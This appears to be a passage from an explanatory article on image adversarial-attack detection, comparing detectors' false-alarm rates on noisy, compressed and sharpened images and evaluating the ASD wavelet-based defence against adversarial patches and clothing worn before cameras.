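Ordinary editing can change a spectrum as much as an attack does. Sharpening that raises the amplitude of the finest waves by 6% raises their power by 12%, the same increase that the ±8/255 perturbation causes at 112 cycles. Gravel, fabric and foliage have strong fine detail even without editing.

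Early detector studies often ignored this problem. *Detecting Adversaries, yet Faltering to Noise?* (2021) lists several detectors that nobody had tested on random noise, and one that could not distinguish noisy images from attacked ones.

*Spatial-Frequency Discriminability for Revealing Adversarial Perturbations* names noise and compression as likely causes of false alarms in its detector. To reduce them, it proposes labeling noisy and compressed images as clean during training. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the published recall and precision for the detector trained this way, assuming equal numbers of clean and attacked images.

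| Clean images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered (baseline) | 6% | 12% |
| With Gaussian noise | 7% | 17% |
| With salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels) | 16% | 17% |
| Compressed | 1.5% | 9% |

The detector can distinguish harmless noise from attacks to some extent, as the paper concludes, but it flags one in six noisy ImageNet photographs. That many false alarms would overwhelm most services, where attacks are rare. The low rates for compressed images may be misleading, because if the attacked images were not compressed as well, the detector could have used the missing compression as a clue.

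A newer detector, described in *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), relies on quantisation and did better on noise, reaching 96.4% accuracy on small images with Gaussian noise. Its precision and recall imply a false-alarm rate of about 3%. The paper cites this as evidence that natural corruptions do not trigger the detector, but the result covers only Gaussian noise. Neither paper's test included sharpened photographs.

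### Patches and textures seen by a camera

Printed attacks have to survive changes in distance, angle and lighting, as well as the camera's processing. They therefore usually use strong, visible patterns that cover only part of the scene, such as a patch on a shirt or a whole garment. The aim is often to stop an object detector from finding the wearer.

These patterns do not keep to one frequency band. When a person moves twice as far from the camera, the pattern looks half as large and its frequencies in the image double. ASD, the spectral decomposition defence released in April 2026, therefore searches several bands. It uses the Haar wavelet transform, which replaces each 2×2 block of pixels, with a and b above c and d, by one sum and three differences:

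$$\tfrac12(a+b+c+d),\quad \tfrac12(b+d-a-c),\quad \tfrac12(c+d-a-b),\quad \tfrac12(a+d-b-c)$$

The sums form a half-size image, to which ASD applies the same transform again. The procedure is:

1. Compute the differences at up to three levels, from fine to coarse detail.
2. At each level, mark the areas where the differences are unusually large.
3. Merge the marked areas from all levels and blur them in the original image.
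4. Run an adversarially trained object detector on the result.
5. Repeat with zero, one, two and three levels, and combine the detections. Using too many levels can blur away a small or distant person, so no single setting suits every image.

Under adaptive attacks with a printed-style patch added digitally, the full system reached an average precision of 88.0%, compared with 75.7% when it used only the finest wavelet band. Replacing wavelets with a Fourier transform or DCT reduced average precision to about 55%, the same as the adversarially trained detector achieved without ASD. A spectrum of the whole image does not show where the patch is, so it is little use for choosing what to blur.

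ASD can also work with a false alarm rate that would make a warning system impractical, because the object detector can usually still find a person after ASD blurs an ordinary pattern on their T-shirt. On clean images, average precision was 96.1% with ASD and 96.0% without it.

The camera test used videos of three people in each of two scenes, wearing adversarial clothes designed against an undefended detector.

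| Defence | AdvTexture clothes | AdvCaT camouflage clothes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 5.9% |
| ASD alone | 85.9% | 19.0% |
| Adversarial training alone | 99.0% | 100% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |

Adversarial training accounts for nearly all of the combined system's success here. On its own, ASD did much worse on the camouflage, which uses only four colours and so has weaker contrasts for the wavelets to detect. The clothes were not designed to evade either defence, so the videos do not test how well ASD would work against clothes designed to evade it.
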